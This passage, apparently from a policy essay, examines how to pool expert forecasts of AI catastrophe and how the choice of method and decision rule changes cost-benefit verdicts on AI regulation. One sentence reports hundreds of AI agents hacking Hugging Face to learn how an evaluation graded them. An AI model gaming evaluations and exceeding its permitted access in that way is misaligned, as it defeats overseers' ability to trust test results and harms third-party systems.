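The AI safety leaders' answers had a median of 25%, a mean of 34.1% and quartiles of 14% and 50%. Four equal groups averaging 10%, 20%, 35% and 71% would fit those figures closely and have a geometric pool of 30%. The usual summaries therefore all fall between 25% and about 34%. Their closeness doesn't make the estimate reliable, because people who think AI is nearly harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety. One critic also complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for sharing a particular set of views. An organiser accepted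 that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

The summary figures also combine estimates of different events. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. So a pooled figure of 34% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction, and may not be one of any single outcome.

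Selection had an even stronger effect at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience nearly the same question as the 2023 Expert Survey, but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median beforehand was 50% and the mean 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the researchers. Switching from median to mean barely changes the Harvard figure but more than triples the researchers'.

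After the event, the audience's median had risen by 20 points and the mean by only 6.4. Of the 89 people, 54 hadn't changed their answer. The median jumped because respondents chose from seven ranges, and the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Ranges also make geometric pooling unreliable for low answers. Kestin and Soares count every answer below 5% as 2.5%, so someone who puts the risk at one in a million is treated the same as someone who puts it at 4%.

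For 18 areas of risk, MIT reports that its experts' average probability of catastrophe is at least 10%, assuming no new safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the collapse of democratic norms. An average of 10% could come from a panel in which everyone said 10%, or one in which half said 20% and half said 0%. The second pattern could arise because the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, so someone with no idea who spread it evenly would put 20% on "catastrophic". A geometric pool would reduce the influence of such answers, but only if the sceptics had entered something other than zero.

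The 18 figures can't be combined into an overall risk either. If each risk had a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they were all aspects of the same event. Linear pooling keeps the probability of each risk consistent with the experts' answers, but it can't recover how the risks overlap, because the experts weren't asked about that.

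LEAP's median risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, which leaves a similar gap. If we weight the scenarios by the panel's disputed percentages (28% slow, 23% rapid, the rest moderate) and assume the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%.

Even that range isn't the panel's median overall forecast, because multiplying the median answers to two questions doesn't generally give the median of the experts' individual results. For example, three experts might give rapid progress a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, put the risk under rapid progress at 30%, 10% and 1% respectively, and see no risk otherwise. Multiplying the medians gives 50% × 10% = 5%, but the experts' overall forecasts are 3%, 5% and 0.9%, with a median of 3%. The organisers could avoid this problem by first calculating each expert's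 overall forecast and then publishing the full set, which would also let readers apply any pooling method they prefer.

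## From pooled risk to expected cost and the case for regulation

The action threshold for a safeguard comes from comparing expected costs with and without it. As before, C is the safeguard's cost, r is the share of the risk it removes and L is the loss from the disaster. If the risk is p, the expected cost is pL without the safeguard and C + (1 − r)pL with it. The second figure is lower when

p > C/(rL)

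The threshold on the right doesn't depend on any forecast of the disaster, so a government can calculate it before choosing a pooling method. If every method gives a figure on the same side of the threshold, the choice of method doesn't affect the decision. For the tournament's individual answers about AI extinction, the linear pool is at least 3.5% and the geometric pool is 0.43%, so choosing between them matters only for safeguards whose thresholds fall between those two figures.

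In this formula, p is the risk *without* the safeguard, but most surveys ask for the risk all things considered, which includes the effect of any regulation that respondents expect. Many respondents do expect some regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% without strict regulation and 2% with it, and is 90% sure the regulation will come. The forecaster will then report a risk of 3.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%). A government that used 3.8% to decide whether to regulate would underestimate the benefit by a factor of more than five. For a safeguard that removes only a tenth of the risk, the error is at most a tenth.

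### Why methods that agree at 50% disagree at 20%

Tammet and colleagues tested how much the wrong pooling method costs in decisions like these. In their simulation, two sources each give a probability that an answer is faulty, and a system either sends the answer for human review or releases it. Review costs C, and releasing a faulty answer costs L. Review prevents the whole loss, so r is 1 and the threshold is C/L. Tammet and colleagues tried thresholds of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, and measured each method's avoidable expense, which is how much more it cost than deciding with advance knowledge of which answers were faulty.

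Linear pooling, geometric pooling and multiplying the odds all had the same cost at a threshold of 50%, but their costs differed at 20% and 80%. When the sources had independent evidence, multiplying the odds was exactly right and the other two methods cost more. At the 20% threshold, for example, their avoidable cost was 0.182L per answer, about 10% above the minimum of 0.165L. When only one of the two forecasts applied, linear pooling achieved the minimum cost and multiplying the odds cost more.

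The tie at 50% follows from algebra. The linear pool of two forecasts is above 50% when p₁ + p₂ > 1. Multiplying the odds gives more than 50% when p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which simplifies to the same condition. Geometric pooling takes the square root of both sides, which doesn't change which side is larger.

This shortcut doesn't work at other thresholds. Forecasts of 10% and 35% give 22.5% under linear pooling, 19.7% under geometric pooling and 5.6% if we multiply the odds, so with a threshold of 20%, only linear pooling leads to a review. With three or more forecasts, the methods can disagree even at a threshold of 50%. For example, the linear pool of 1%, 60% and 95% is 52%, but the geometric pool is 40%.

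This also affects how to read the earlier accuracy tests. Tammet and colleagues explain that the Brier and logarithmic scores each add up the losses from decisions at every possible threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score weights a threshold c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.12% counts about 200 times as much as one of 50%. A method can therefore have a good Brier score on ordinary questions and still be a poor guide for safeguards with very low thresholds, which are common when the possible loss is human extinction.

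### A worked example

Suppose extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, we value each life at $1 million, and a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk. The loss L is $8,200 trillion, and rL is $820 trillion. If the safeguard costs $1 trillion once, the threshold is 1/820, or 0.12%. If it costs $1 trillion a year for 75 years, and we don't discount future costs, the threshold is 75/820, or 9.1%.

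| Estimate | Risk | $1 trillion once (threshold 0.12%) | $1 trillion a year (threshold 9.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Expert Survey, mean | 16.2% | Worth it | Worth it |
| 2023 Expert Survey, median | 5% | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Tournament, linear pool | 3.5–8.9% | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Tournament, geometric pool | 0.43% | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Tournament, extremized from 50% | 0.03% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

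The tournament's linear and geometric pools differ at least eightfold but support the same decision in both cases. In the Expert Survey, the mean and median differ only about threefold but lead to opposite decisions about the annual programme. The survey's mean of 16.2% is a weak basis for that decision because the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anyone. If half of the 16.2% came from such outcomes and we counted no loss for them, the remaining 8.1% would fall below the threshold.

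Extremizing reverses the decision about the one-off safeguard only because the baseline is 50%. With a baseline of 0.1%, the figure in the last row would be 0.9%, well above the threshold.

Wrongly rejecting the one-off safeguard would also lose more than wrongly buying it. If the risk is 0.43%, the safeguard is worth $3.5 trillion, so rejecting it would lose $2.5 trillion. If the risk is 0.03%, the safeguard is worth only $0.25 trillion, so buying it would waste $0.75 trillion. A government choosing between these two figures should therefore buy the safeguard if it thinks the higher one has at least a one-in-four chance of being right.

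### Changing the assumptions

Many of the assumptions affect the threshold as much as the pooling method affects the risk estimate. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column shows when the tournament's linear and geometric pools, or the survey's mean and median, fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

| Assumption | Threshold, one-off cost | Threshold, annual cost | Where pooling changes the decision |
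|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.12% | 9.1% | Survey, annual cost |
| $10 million per life | 0.012% | 0.91% | Tournament, annual cost |
| Safeguard removes 1% of the risk | 1.2% | 91% | Tournament, one-off cost |
| 3% annual discount rate | 0.31% | 9.1% | Survey, annual cost |
| 7% annual discount rate | 0.64% | 9.1% | Tournament, one-off cost; survey, annual cost |

The discounted rows assume that the danger is spread evenly over the 75 years. Discounting then reduces annual costs and expected losses by the same proportion, so the annual threshold stays at 9.1%. The one-off threshold rises because the cost is paid now, at full value, while most of the losses it prevents are decades away. At 3%, a loss spread evenly over 75 years counts for about 40% of its undiscounted value, so the threshold rises from 0.12% to about 0.31%. If all the danger came in the 75th year, the one-off threshold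 would be 1.1%.

Both discount rates are realistic. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses 2% and 3%, while the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. An official who switched from 3% to 7%, probably without thinking about pooling, would make the case for the one-off safeguard depend on how the tournament's forecasts were pooled.

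The thresholds also depend on the size of the disaster. If it killed a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, the thresholds in the original example would rise tenfold, to 1.2% and 91%. LEAP's median forecasts for a catastrophe of at least that size by 2100 are 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress, so both would justify the one-off cost but not the annual one. Counting future generations would lower the thresholds, by an amount that depends on how many future people we count and how much we value their lives.

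### What published cost-benefit studies assume

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they care only about people alive today. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They rely on Ord, the philosopher who defended linear pooling in the 2021 debate, for its probability over the next century. Ord's estimates are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade.

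Shulman and Thornley then consider a US programme that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgment, reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, still more than the cost. With assumptions they find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

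Shulman and Thornley assume that the programme reduces risk by a set number of percentage points, not by a share of the total, so the total risk matters to their calculation only because it limits how much the programme can remove. Removing 0.1 points from a risk of 1.85% means preventing about one catastrophe in 18. Their assumption that the programme could do this is a judgment, not a measured effect.

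The programme is also mostly about pandemics, with AI safety and governance accounting for at most $10 billion of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious valuation, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. With Ord's estimate of 10% a century, the spending would have to remove 0.15% of the AI risk. With the tournament's forecasts, spread evenly over the decades to 2100, it would have to remove about 3% under geometric pooling and about 40% under extremized pooling. Research funding on this scale is therefore easy to justify under linear or geometric pooling, but not under extremizing from 50%.

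In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the US response to Covid-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3% and reduced economic activity cost about 4% of GDP. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

Jones's model assumes a 1% risk of extinction from AI in about ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these values, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, satisfies

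e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (risk ÷ 1%) × (1 − s)²

The left side rises with spending because the cheapest reductions in risk come first. The last term on the right falls because people value their remaining consumption more as they give up more of it.

| Risk of extinction without spending | Best annual spending |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP |

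When a government is setting a budget rather than accepting or rejecting a single safeguard, almost any change in the pooled risk changes how much it should spend. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 2%. Their linear pool is 1.05%, which justifies spending 16.4% of GDP, while their geometric pool is 0.45%, which justifies 7.2%. Averaging the budgets each expert would choose gives 11.6%. In Jones's model the benefit of spending is proportional to the risk, so a government that treats the experts as rival models, each equally likely to be right, should use the linear pool and spend 16.4%.

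Optimal spending in the model is zero when the risk is below about 0.24%. The cut-off falls to about 0.20% in a version where the danger arrives after 20 years, which is the closest match for the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2050. The group medians for those forecasts pool to 0.57% linearly and 0.18% geometrically. Optimal spending is therefore 6.7% of GDP every year under linear pooling and zero under geometric pooling, although 0.18% is so close to the cut-off that a small change in any assumption would reverse the result.

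Jones deals with uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with different values. When the risk is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 2%, the best budget averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs. Raising the top of the range to 10% increases the average to 20.7% and lowers the share of runs with a zero budget to about an eighth. Jones cites the Expert Survey's medians of 5% and 10% but deliberately uses lower figures.

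The model's weakest assumption is how much risk spending removes, for which there is hardly any evidence. If a given amount of money removed a fifth as much risk as Jones assumes, the best budget would be zero even with a 1% risk. There may also be too few useful projects to spend the money on. For the US, 15.8% of GDP is about $4.4 trillion a year, roughly 110 times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's whole programme. Jones's results are good evidence that reducing a 1% risk is enormously valuable, but much weaker evidence that governments know how to reduce it by spending money.

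### Disclosure laws and audits

Actual laws cost much less than the amounts considered in either study. California's SB 53, the first US state law specifically on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models), took effect in January 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protects whistleblowers, and sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists civil penalties of up to $1 million. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

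New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the three laws as transparency legislation and called for binding technical tests as well.

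Suppose the three laws together cost $1 billion a year for 75 years, which is probably too high for the disclosure rules alone. To justify that cost at the worked example's value for human lives, they would have to remove 0.03% of the extinction risk under the tournament's linear pool, 0.2% under the geometric pool and 3% under the extremized pool. The first two thresholds are very low. A critic could still argue that publishing a safety framework doesn't change what a company does, in which case the laws would fail a cost-benefit test whatever the probability of extinction. Changing the pooling method can't resolve that disagreement, because it is about r.

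Laws this cheap might pay for themselves by preventing ordinary harms. LEAP's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. If the laws prevented a twentieth of the $24 billion difference, they would save $1.2 billion that year, more than their assumed annual cost. The median expert also gives a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, but that forecast doesn't imply any particular expected cost. At $1 million per life, 50 deaths are a loss of $50 million, which is 2,000 times smaller than $100 billion.

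### Waiting periods and the cost of delay

The main drawback of stricter proposals is delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The developer could still sell that model, so the public would wait longer only for its successors.

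Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay had freed staff to work on security, and that they had found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. How much a delay reduces risk depends largely on how developers use the time.

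Waiting periods can delay progress by more than their own length, because each generation of models helps to build the next. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and a wait of 14 days by about four weeks. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume the wait applies to every improvement in the models. By contrast, Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay.

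If AI would save lives, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Shulman and Thornley also warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures. An earlier paper by Jones weighed a one-off risk of extinction against economic growth of 10% a year, and found that people should accept fairly large risks if AI also lowers mortality.

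A calculation that counts the deaths from a catastrophe should therefore also count the deaths that a delay would cause. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths worldwide, and that delaying AI postpones this benefit equally long. A five-month delay would then cause 8.3 million deaths, or 0.10% of the world's 8.2 billion people. It would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than 0.10 percentage points. The dollar value of a life doesn't affect this threshold, because it applies equally to both sides.

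The next table shows the share of the extinction risk that a delay would have to remove to break even.

| Estimate of the risk | 4 weeks | 5 months | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey mean, 16.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Survey median, 5% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 49% |
| Tournament, linear pool, at least 3.5% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 7.0% | 70% |
| Tournament, geometric pool, 0.43% | 4.4% | 24% | 57% | Impossible |
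| Tournament, extremized from 50%, 0.03% | 63% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The choice of pooling method matters much more here than it did for disclosure laws. To be worthwhile, a five-month delay has to remove about one thirty-fifth of the risk under the tournament's linear pool, which seems achievable if developers use the time well, but nearly a quarter under the geometric pool. A ten-year delay could be worthwhile under the linear pool, but under the geometric pool it would cause more deaths than it prevented even if it eliminated the risk.

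The figure of 20 million deaths a year is only a guess, and the table leaves out the economic growth that a delay would also postpone. On the other hand, most people who die of disease are old. If a cure gave them an average of 15 more years, while extinction took an average of 40 years from each person, counting years of life would reduce every figure in the table by more than half.

A delay could also increase the risk. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If they were less careful, r would be negative, and a higher pooled risk would make the pause look worse. Lifland disagrees, and reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the US alone could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland therefore recommends pausing as soon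 as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. The two could hold these positions even if they agreed on the probability of catastrophe.

### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

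The pause and the ban need separate calculations. If the agency took a year to write its rules, the pause would have to meet the one-year figures in the table. The cost of the ban depends on what counts as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban might therefore rule out many of the systems that Amodei hopes will cure diseases.

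If the ban prevented all the cures in the earlier example for 75 years, 1.5 billion people, or 18% of humanity, would die for lack of them. Even if the ban removed all the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the risk was above 18%. This threshold is higher than the Expert Survey's mean of 16.2%, but lower than either pool of the AI safety leaders' answers. If less capable AI could still provide half of the cures, the threshold would fall to 9.1%, and the ban would be worthwhile at the survey's mean but not at its median. The threshold would be lower still if Congress repealed the ban once researchers had learned to build the banned systems safely, or if we counted future generations.

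These figures assume that the ban works everywhere. The bill would commit the US to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, but it can't bind other countries. If they kept developing it and the ban removed only a tenth of the risk, the 9.1% threshold would become 91%, and neither the researchers' nor the AI safety leaders' answers would justify the ban under any pooling method.

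## What decision theory recommends under deep disagreement

Every calculation so far has relied on a probability of catastrophe. Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), think governments shouldn't use probabilities of AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that the estimates are guesses, and that pooling may not improve them because most forecasters might share the same biases.

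### Policy without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor write that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable model or a good track record. Astronomers can justify a probability for a large asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a large one should occur. No past event closely resembles extinction from AI, and nobody has a reliable model of how it would happen.

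Track records don't help much either, because they hardly reveal whether someone overestimates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart by the logarithmic score and about a trillion by the Brier score. If they forecast the same events and were compared only where they differ, roughly 1,100 events with true probabilities below 1% would usually be enough under the logarithmic score. Nobody has anything like that many resolved questions about rare AI disasters, so this test isn't practical either.

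They also argue on political grounds that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI must therefore be able to explain the probability it relies on to the people affected. They don't object to companies using such forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects, where a good track record is evidence of reliability.

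Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that there is probably no sensible number for the risk that AI destroys humanity, or even a sensible range, because nobody knows how many ways there are to survive. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four: AI hits a technical barrier, people ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But safe AI may be the best tool for detecting dangerous AI, so if nobody can make AI safe, detection will probably fail too. Allowing for this raises the risk to 9.4%. There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one, again at 50%, lowers the original figure to 3.1%, and adding four lowers it to 0.39%.

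Decision theorists often distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from ambiguity, where they can list the possible outcomes but don't know the probabilities. When they can't even list the outcomes, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) calls this uncertainty. Leonard Savage, who provided the standard foundation for expected utility theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory in such cases. The possibility of unknown ways to survive, which Grossi raises, suggests that AI extinction is one of them.

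In their later *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call cost-benefit analysis based on these probabilities "unviable" and add that nobody can reliably say what the policies would do. They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Examples include incident reporting, whistleblower protections and research funding. They oppose limits on who can build or release powerful models.

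In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They were responding to a series of incidents, including one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They now see an urgent need for technical work and legislation to keep such agents under control, and want developers to be liable for what their agents do. This case for action is based on incidents that have already happened, so it doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction.

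*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Another of its examples is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects treating speculative risks as a separate category. The asteroid example supports that objection, because YR4 was well worth tracking while the estimate stood at 2%.

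### What a refusal to estimate implies

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose a policy. Suppose three experts put the risk of a disaster at 0.1%, 3% and 30%, and that a disaster would cause a loss of 100. Doing nothing costs 0. Moderate rules cost 1 and remove 30% of the risk, while strict rules cost 6 and remove 60%. As before, the expected cost of a policy is C + (1 − r)pL.

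| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 3% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Moderate rules | 1.1 | 3.1 | 22 |
| Strict rules | 6.0 | 7.2 | 18 |

Moderate rules are better than nothing if the risk is above 3.3% (1/30), and strict rules are better than moderate ones if it is above 16.7% (5/30). A legislator who does nothing because the estimates are unreliable therefore makes the same choice as one who is confident that the risk is below 3.3%. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that if the estimates are so unreliable, it is hard to be confident in the essay's claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and that it would increase the risk.

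This reply is good, but it doesn't prove that everyone who acts must have a probability in mind. The legislator may think that coercive rules are wrong unless the government can justify them publicly, even if the risk is 10%. A person's choices may also fit no single probability. Suppose someone values every bet at its lowest expected payoff within the experts' range of 0.1% to 30%. A ticket that pays 100 if the disaster happens is worth 0.1 to them, and one that pays 100 if it doesn't is worth 70. The first price implies a 0.1% probability of disaster, and the second 30%.

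That person is ambiguity averse. They would refuse to pay 15 for the first ticket or 75 for the second, and so miss a sure profit of 10, because the two together cost 90 and always pay 100.

### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Several decision rules use all three forecasts without first reducing them to one number. The table gives each policy's score under these rules and under the pooling methods, with equal weights. The policy with the lowest score is best.

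| Rule | Nothing | Moderate | Strict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, linear pool (11.0%) | 11.0 | 8.7 | 10.4 | Moderate |
| Expected cost, geometric pool (2.3%) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 6.9 | Nothing |
| Expected cost, median (3%) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | Nothing |
| Worst case | 30 | 22 | 18 | Strict |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, squared costs | 303 | 165 | 137 | Strict |
| Minimax regret | 12 | 4.0 | 5.9 | Moderate |

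The simplest way to avoid pooling is to require unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) uses the economist Truman Bewley's version, in which one option is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. In the example, this rule ranks none of the three policies above any other. Bewley suggested keeping the status quo unless some alternative beats it under every probability, which here means doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position when they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

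**The worst case.** Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) proposed judging each option by the least favourable probability in the set P. In terms of costs, the rule is to choose the policy a that minimizes

the maximum, over all p in P, of cost(a, p)

The highest forecast is the least favourable for all three policies, so the rule compares 30, 22 and 18 and selects the strict-rules policy. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes later work in which Gilboa, Schmeidler and others defend this rule as a form of the precautionary principle, for use when experts disagree and unanimity does not settle the choice.

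The rule ignores how many experts hold each view. If 97 more experts said 0.1%, it would still choose strict rules because of the one at 30%. It can also sacrifice a lot to improve the worst outcome slightly, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out. Suppose the third expert instead thinks the risk is 95% and that only strict rules would help, by lowering it to 88%. The three policies' worst-case losses would then be 95, 96 and 94. The rule would choose strict rules to save 1 if this expert is right, although they would waste 5.9 if the most sceptical expert is right.

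The worst-case rule can also lead people to abandon their plans when they learn something new. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A gambler wins if a ball drawn at random is yellow or matches a colour they choose, red or black. Choosing black guarantees a two-thirds chance of winning, while choosing red guarantees only one-third, so a gambler who follows the worst-case rule plans to choose black. If they then learn that the ball isn't yellow, they will switch to red, because there may be no black balls. A regulator who follows the same rule might promise a response to some warning sign and then do something else when the sign appears.

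**Smooth ambiguity aversion.** Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed a less extreme rule. The decision maker gives each expert a weight, calculates the expected cost under each forecast, and then penalizes high expected costs more than proportionally. The rule is to choose the policy that minimizes

w₁φ(cost(a, p₁)) + … + wₙφ(cost(a, pₙ))

where φ is a curve that gets steeper as costs rise. If φ squares the costs, the strict rules win, because the moderate rules' 22 counts for much more than the strict rules' 18. With equal weights and φ(x) = xᵏ, an exponent of 1 gives the same choice as linear pooling, and the choice switches from moderate to strict rules at about 1.5. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) notes that the worst-case rule is a limiting case of this approach.

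However, the government still has to weight the experts, as in linear pooling, and must also choose how steep the curve is, which the survey data can't determine. Squaring costs also makes the choice of policy depend on unrelated costs. If society had to pay an extra 100 for something else under every policy, moderate rules would come out best again. An exponential curve avoids this problem, but the government would still have to choose its steepness.

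**Minimax regret.** The regret of a policy is how much more it costs than the best available policy would have cost. The rule is to choose the policy that minimizes

the maximum, over all p in P, of cost(a, p) − (lowest cost of any policy at p)

If the risk is 30%, doing nothing costs 12 more than strict rules, and moderate rules cost 4 more than strict rules. If the risk is 0.1%, strict rules cost 5.9 more than doing nothing. Moderate rules have the smallest maximum regret, 4.

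The economist Charles Manski and colleagues have applied this rule to climate policy. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) pairs six climate models with seven discount rates, making 42 combinations. It compares the best policy for each combination, plus a policy of doing nothing to reduce emissions. The result favours a fairly low discount rate. The rule is attractive for AI because it doesn't require estimates of how likely each expert is to be right, and because a scenario affects the result only if the choice of policy matters there. In the example with the 95% forecast, the rule would recommend doing nothing.

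In the original example, only the highest and lowest forecasts affect the result, so experts who want stricter rules could get them by exaggerating. If the highest forecast rose from 30% to 37%, the method would recommend strict rules. Removing that expert from the panel would change the recommendation to doing nothing. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) makes a related criticism of the climate work, which assumed that one of six models must be correct. It suggests adding the possibility that none of them is, and letting the planner specify the degree to which each model belongs on the list. This describes the planner's uncertainty more accurately, but the planner must then estimate the losses under each policy if every model were wrong.

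Minimax regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose the list also includes a ban that costs 12 and removes all the risk. If the risk is 30%, the ban is the best policy, so the regret of moderate rules rises from 4 to 10 and that of strict rules from 0 to 6. The ban's own maximum regret is 11.9. Minimax regret now recommends strict rules, so adding a policy can change the recommendation even if that policy is not chosen. Linear pooling would still favour moderate rules.

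**Confidence-based choice.** The decision theorists Brian Hill and Richard Bradley have developed an approach in which more important decisions need more reliable beliefs. The decision maker starts with a narrow range of probabilities, which they hold with little confidence, and surrounds it with wider ranges that they hold with more. The stakes determine which range to use. A common version then applies the worst-case rule:

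minimize the maximum, over all p in P(stakes), of cost(a, p)

Suppose a government's central estimate of the risk is 3%. It is fairly confident that the risk is between 1% and 10%, and very confident that it is between 0.1% and 30%. If the government uses only the central estimate, it does nothing. If it uses the 1% to 10% range, it chooses moderate rules, because their worst-case loss is 8, compared with 10 for either doing nothing or strict rules. If it uses the 0.1% to 30% range, it chooses strict rules.

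Careful people often behave this way. A government might start a small research programme because of a rough estimate but want much better grounds before closing an industry. The approach also explains how two people can agree about the evidence and the stakes but still draw opposite conclusions, because they disagree about what to do by default when confidence is low. If both use the widest range, the one who follows the worst-case rule will favour strict regulation, while the one who follows Bewley's rule of keeping the status quo will favour doing nothing.

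The main difficulty is deciding which range goes with which stakes. If any chance of extinction counts as the highest possible stakes, the government will always use the widest range, and the approach becomes the worst-case rule. It also matters which experts disagree. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) proposes a model in which disagreement between more important experts makes the decision maker ambiguity averse, while the same disagreement between less important ones can have the opposite effect. That seems reasonable, but it requires ranking the experts, which is as controversial for AI as the probabilities.

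### Pooling beliefs and values separately

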